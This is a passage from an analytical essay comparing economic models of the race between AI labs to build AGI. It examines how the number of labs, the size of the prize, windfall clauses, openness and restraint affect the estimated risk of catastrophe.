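In the 25% scenario, the contested race with five labs is more dangerous than the original race with three. Much of the hurdle in this scenario comes from Nr, which grows with every new lab and doesn't depend on the prize, so weakening the contest barely changes Nr.

Gan doesn't model how many labs a smaller prize would attract. A smaller prize could drive some out. Development costs already leave room for only a few companies at the frontier, so a price war might reduce three labs to two. The risk would then fall both because the prize is smaller and because fewer labs are competing for it.

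### Does another competitor always add danger?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a more divided industry is more dangerous. In its model, firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. A new lab in Gan's model brings its own chips, whereas here a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, and a larger share of it goes to speed.

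They also find that each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so unsafe that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, in a UChicago Harris article (2026), is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it lowers risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers have room to pursue it alongside new capabilities. A price war that cuts the income of two or three leading companies could therefore make the race more dangerous, even though it also shrinks the prize.

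An earlier paper by one of the same economists reaches the opposite conclusion about numbers. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that each further one makes the race safer. Players choose how loosely to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger. A catastrophe happens if the least restricted version passes some unknown danger point. The chance of one, when the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, is

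1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + v/N)/(av)])

Here v is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe, and a is how strongly the outcome favours the most powerful technology. When v is 0.1 and a is 30, the risk is 42% with two players, 39% with three and 32% with five. Halving a lowers the risk to 26% with two players and 19% with five. In this model, risk falls when the most powerful technology has less of an advantage and when there are more players.

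Polborn's and Gan's models disagree because they differ in how much of the added risk each competitor takes into account. In Polborn's model, the player who goes furthest sets the risk for everyone. A player who goes a little further than the rest faces all of the added risk, however many rivals there are, and a larger field makes that extra step less likely to win. In Gan's model, each lab's frontier carries only a share of the hazard, so a lab in a crowded field can speed up without raising the total much. Polborn's assumption suits a danger built into a technology that everyone uses, such as a shared method that fails above some level of capability. Gan's suits separate accidents at separate companies, which seems closer to the present industry, though most developers train their models in similar ways.

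Polborn's result also describes the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is completely reckless, because one careful player can't lower a risk the others have already created.

### If one lab slows down

A contested prize also changes how rivals respond when one lab shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can make the race safer by credibly committing to caution, since its competitors should then slow down as well. But Gan finds that when labs are moving at similar speeds and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize, Π, is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of labs. The prize must therefore be more than three times B with three labs, and more than 15 times B with five.

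This happens because the remaining labs become more likely to win. If the prize is large, they now have much more to lose from a catastrophe, so they become more careful. If it is small, they have only a little more to lose, so they speed up to take advantage. A smaller prize and a larger field therefore both make other labs less likely to follow when one lab holds back. Even in Gan's main scenario, where a lab slows all the way to the pace of a common rule, its two rivals cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

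The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study restraint between two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and pacing means moving no faster than that. If going beyond safety research carries a constant hazard, there are two thresholds:

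- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and neither will stick to pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

A contested market affects these thresholds differently depending on why the prize has shrunk. The table uses invented growth rates and sets g at one half.

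| Case | α per year | β per year | Hazard needed for pacing | Hazard that rules out constant racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| A firm's own progress earns it less | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| A rival's progress costs it less | 20% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |

If customers pay less for the newest models, α falls and pacing becomes easier. But if a firm loses less when its rival advances, β falls and pacing becomes harder. Racing together is then more profitable for both firms, so it takes a greater danger to make them slow down. In the 2013 model, a better outcome for the loser always makes the race safer or leaves it unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep earning more as they both advance, so reducing the harm each does to the other isn't enough to slow them down.

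In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sometimes pauses to let the follower catch up, after which both move at the pace of safety research. This works only if the leader can see what its rival is doing. If firms keep new models private for six months, a firm that cheats can race for six months before anyone notices. With g at one half, it gains three months of full-speed progress, which it can keep even if its rival then starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who track unreleased models.

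### Sharing the prize on purpose

A contested market shares the prize by letting in competitors, but policy could share it without adding any. Under a windfall clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the 2013 race model.

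Suppose a clause makes the winner give away a share t of the prize. Let d measure how bad the firms think that donation is, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies the winner's margin, e, by (1 − t)/(1 − td). If e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of its closest rival chooses 40% safety without the clause. If d is 0.4, giving away half the prize lowers the margin to about 0.31 and raises safety to 64%. Giving away 71% raises safety to 100%.

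The leader gains from this promise, which replaces a 40% chance of enjoying a prize worth 1 with the certainty of enjoying something worth about 0.71, counting the value the leader puts on the good causes. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and that learning who is ahead seldom makes them want to leave.

The calculation works so well partly because nothing else changes in it, so the leader keeps its head start and no new rivals appear. The hard part is making the promise believable, because a company that had built transformative AI might have the power to disrupt any court case against it, as O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout can stop it. And it shares money more easily than power, so it would do little for a government that fears military defeat.

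Complete openness would go further. Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, with its 6% risk. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so each would bear all the danger it added. Open-weight models are a poor approximation of this because they arrive months after frontier models and reveal only part of how their developers made them. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

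Rules that don't change the prize reduce the risk less. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every lab in Gan's model to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would also raise the share spent on research from 50% to 75%. The risk would therefore fall only from 75% to 54%, a slightly smaller reduction than halving κ would produce.

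### Dangers outside the models

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an AI failure or a loss of human control. The model leaves out the risk that a company or government takes control of everyone else using AI that works as intended. A contested race lowers that risk, since several developers with similar systems can resist one another and a government can switch suppliers. An estimate that omits that risk will understate how much contested returns improve safety.

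On the other hand, more people would hold dangerous capabilities. Suppose each developer with a given system has a 1% chance a year of letting it cause a catastrophe, through theft, misuse or an accident. If these chances are independent, three developers create a risk of about 3% a year, and ten create almost 10%. Open weights increase the risk because nobody can recall them. The delay before followers catch up reduces it a little by giving others time to fix their software, as with Mythos.

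Safety budgets may also shrink, and the airline records from the last section suggest that small, unprofitable firms are the most likely to cut them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company can lose market share by delaying a release for more tests, a loss that a company with large margins can absorb more easily.

A contested race also leaves no one with the long lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety, but losing a lead does less harm when the prize is contested. In Gan's main scenario, a three-month pause by a lab that is level with two rivals lowers its chance of winning from 33% to about 29%. If arriving first is half as decisive, the chance drops only to 31%. Which matters more, the shorter time for a pause or the smaller loss from taking one, depends on whether the developer cares mainly about profit or believes that only it can be trusted to arrive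 first.

### Labs race for the prize they expect

Every figure above assumes that labs know how much arriving first is worth. In practice, they choose their speed before anyone can know this. If three labs believe κ is 0.075 when it is really half that, they will still spend half their computing power on research, and the risk will still be 75% even though the prize is smaller.

Competitors can greatly overestimate the prize, as did the scientists who overestimated how much being beaten to publication would hurt them. Investors' expectations add to the pressure. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay that doubts the first lab to reach AGI will collect a windfall, cites a share-sale filing in which SpaceX, which owns xAI, describes a potential market of $28.5 trillion. About 80% of that is business software, and that portion alone would be roughly four times the size of today's global market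 for IT and software. A company that has raised money on such hopes can't easily slow down when its own researchers begin to doubt them.

A lab also has to guess what its rivals believe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first and deploy later. A larger first-mover advantage makes premature deployment more likely. But for some values of that advantage, the model has several equilibria, and the firms may rush only because each expects the other to. The paper calls this a race driven by "fear of missing out". Evidence that the prize is modest could end such a race, but only if both firms saw it and each knew that the other had.

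Choi and colleagues also describe a case in which competition makes firms too slow. If tests are unreliable and the firms' systems are likely to share the same faults, each firm would rather let the other deploy first and learn from what goes wrong. This free-riding is worthwhile only if the second firm can still win enough customers, so it is more likely when returns are contested.

### Combining the two cases

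An estimate of race-driven risk has to account for both the case where the winner takes all and the case where rivals share the gains. The simplest way is to estimate the risk in each case and weight it by how likely labs believe that case is, because their beliefs determine how fast they develop AI.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that labs treat the race as winner-take-all, and an 80% chance that they treat arriving first as half as decisive as in Gan's main scenario. With three labs in both cases, the risk in the 75% scenario is 0.2 × 81% + 0.8 × 49%, or about 55%. If the contested case has five labs instead, the risk is 0.2 × 81% + 0.8 × 66%, or 69%. Adding those two labs raises the estimate more than increasing the chance that labs treat the race as winner-take-all from 20% to 50% would.

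In the 25% scenario, the same weights give a risk of about 19% with three labs. With five labs in the contested case, the risk is about 29% whatever the weights, because both cases are equally dangerous. Someone who uses the lower figure should therefore spend less effort deciding whether the winner takes all and more estimating how many labs will compete.

The labs may be unsure how decisive arriving first is. Suppose it is equally likely to be half or twice as decisive as in the main scenario. If the labs know which is true, the risk is 49% in the first case and 81% in the second, an average of 65%. If they don't know, each lab acts on the average κ, which is 1.25 times its value in the main scenario. The hurdle is then about 10%, high enough that every lab puts all it can into research, and the risk is 81%. A modest chance of a huge prize can therefore keep labs putting all they can into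 research even if they think a contested market is more likely.

Dangers outside the model need separate estimates for the winner-take-all and contested races. In the winner-take-all race, 19% of outcomes avoid an AI catastrophe. If a fifth of those ended in permanent domination by the winner, that would add about four points to the 81% risk of catastrophe. In the contested race with five labs, 34% of outcomes avoid a catastrophe. If misuse by one of the many developers ruined a tenth of those, that would add about three points to the 66% risk. Both fractions are invented, and a claim that a contested race is safer overall needs real ones.
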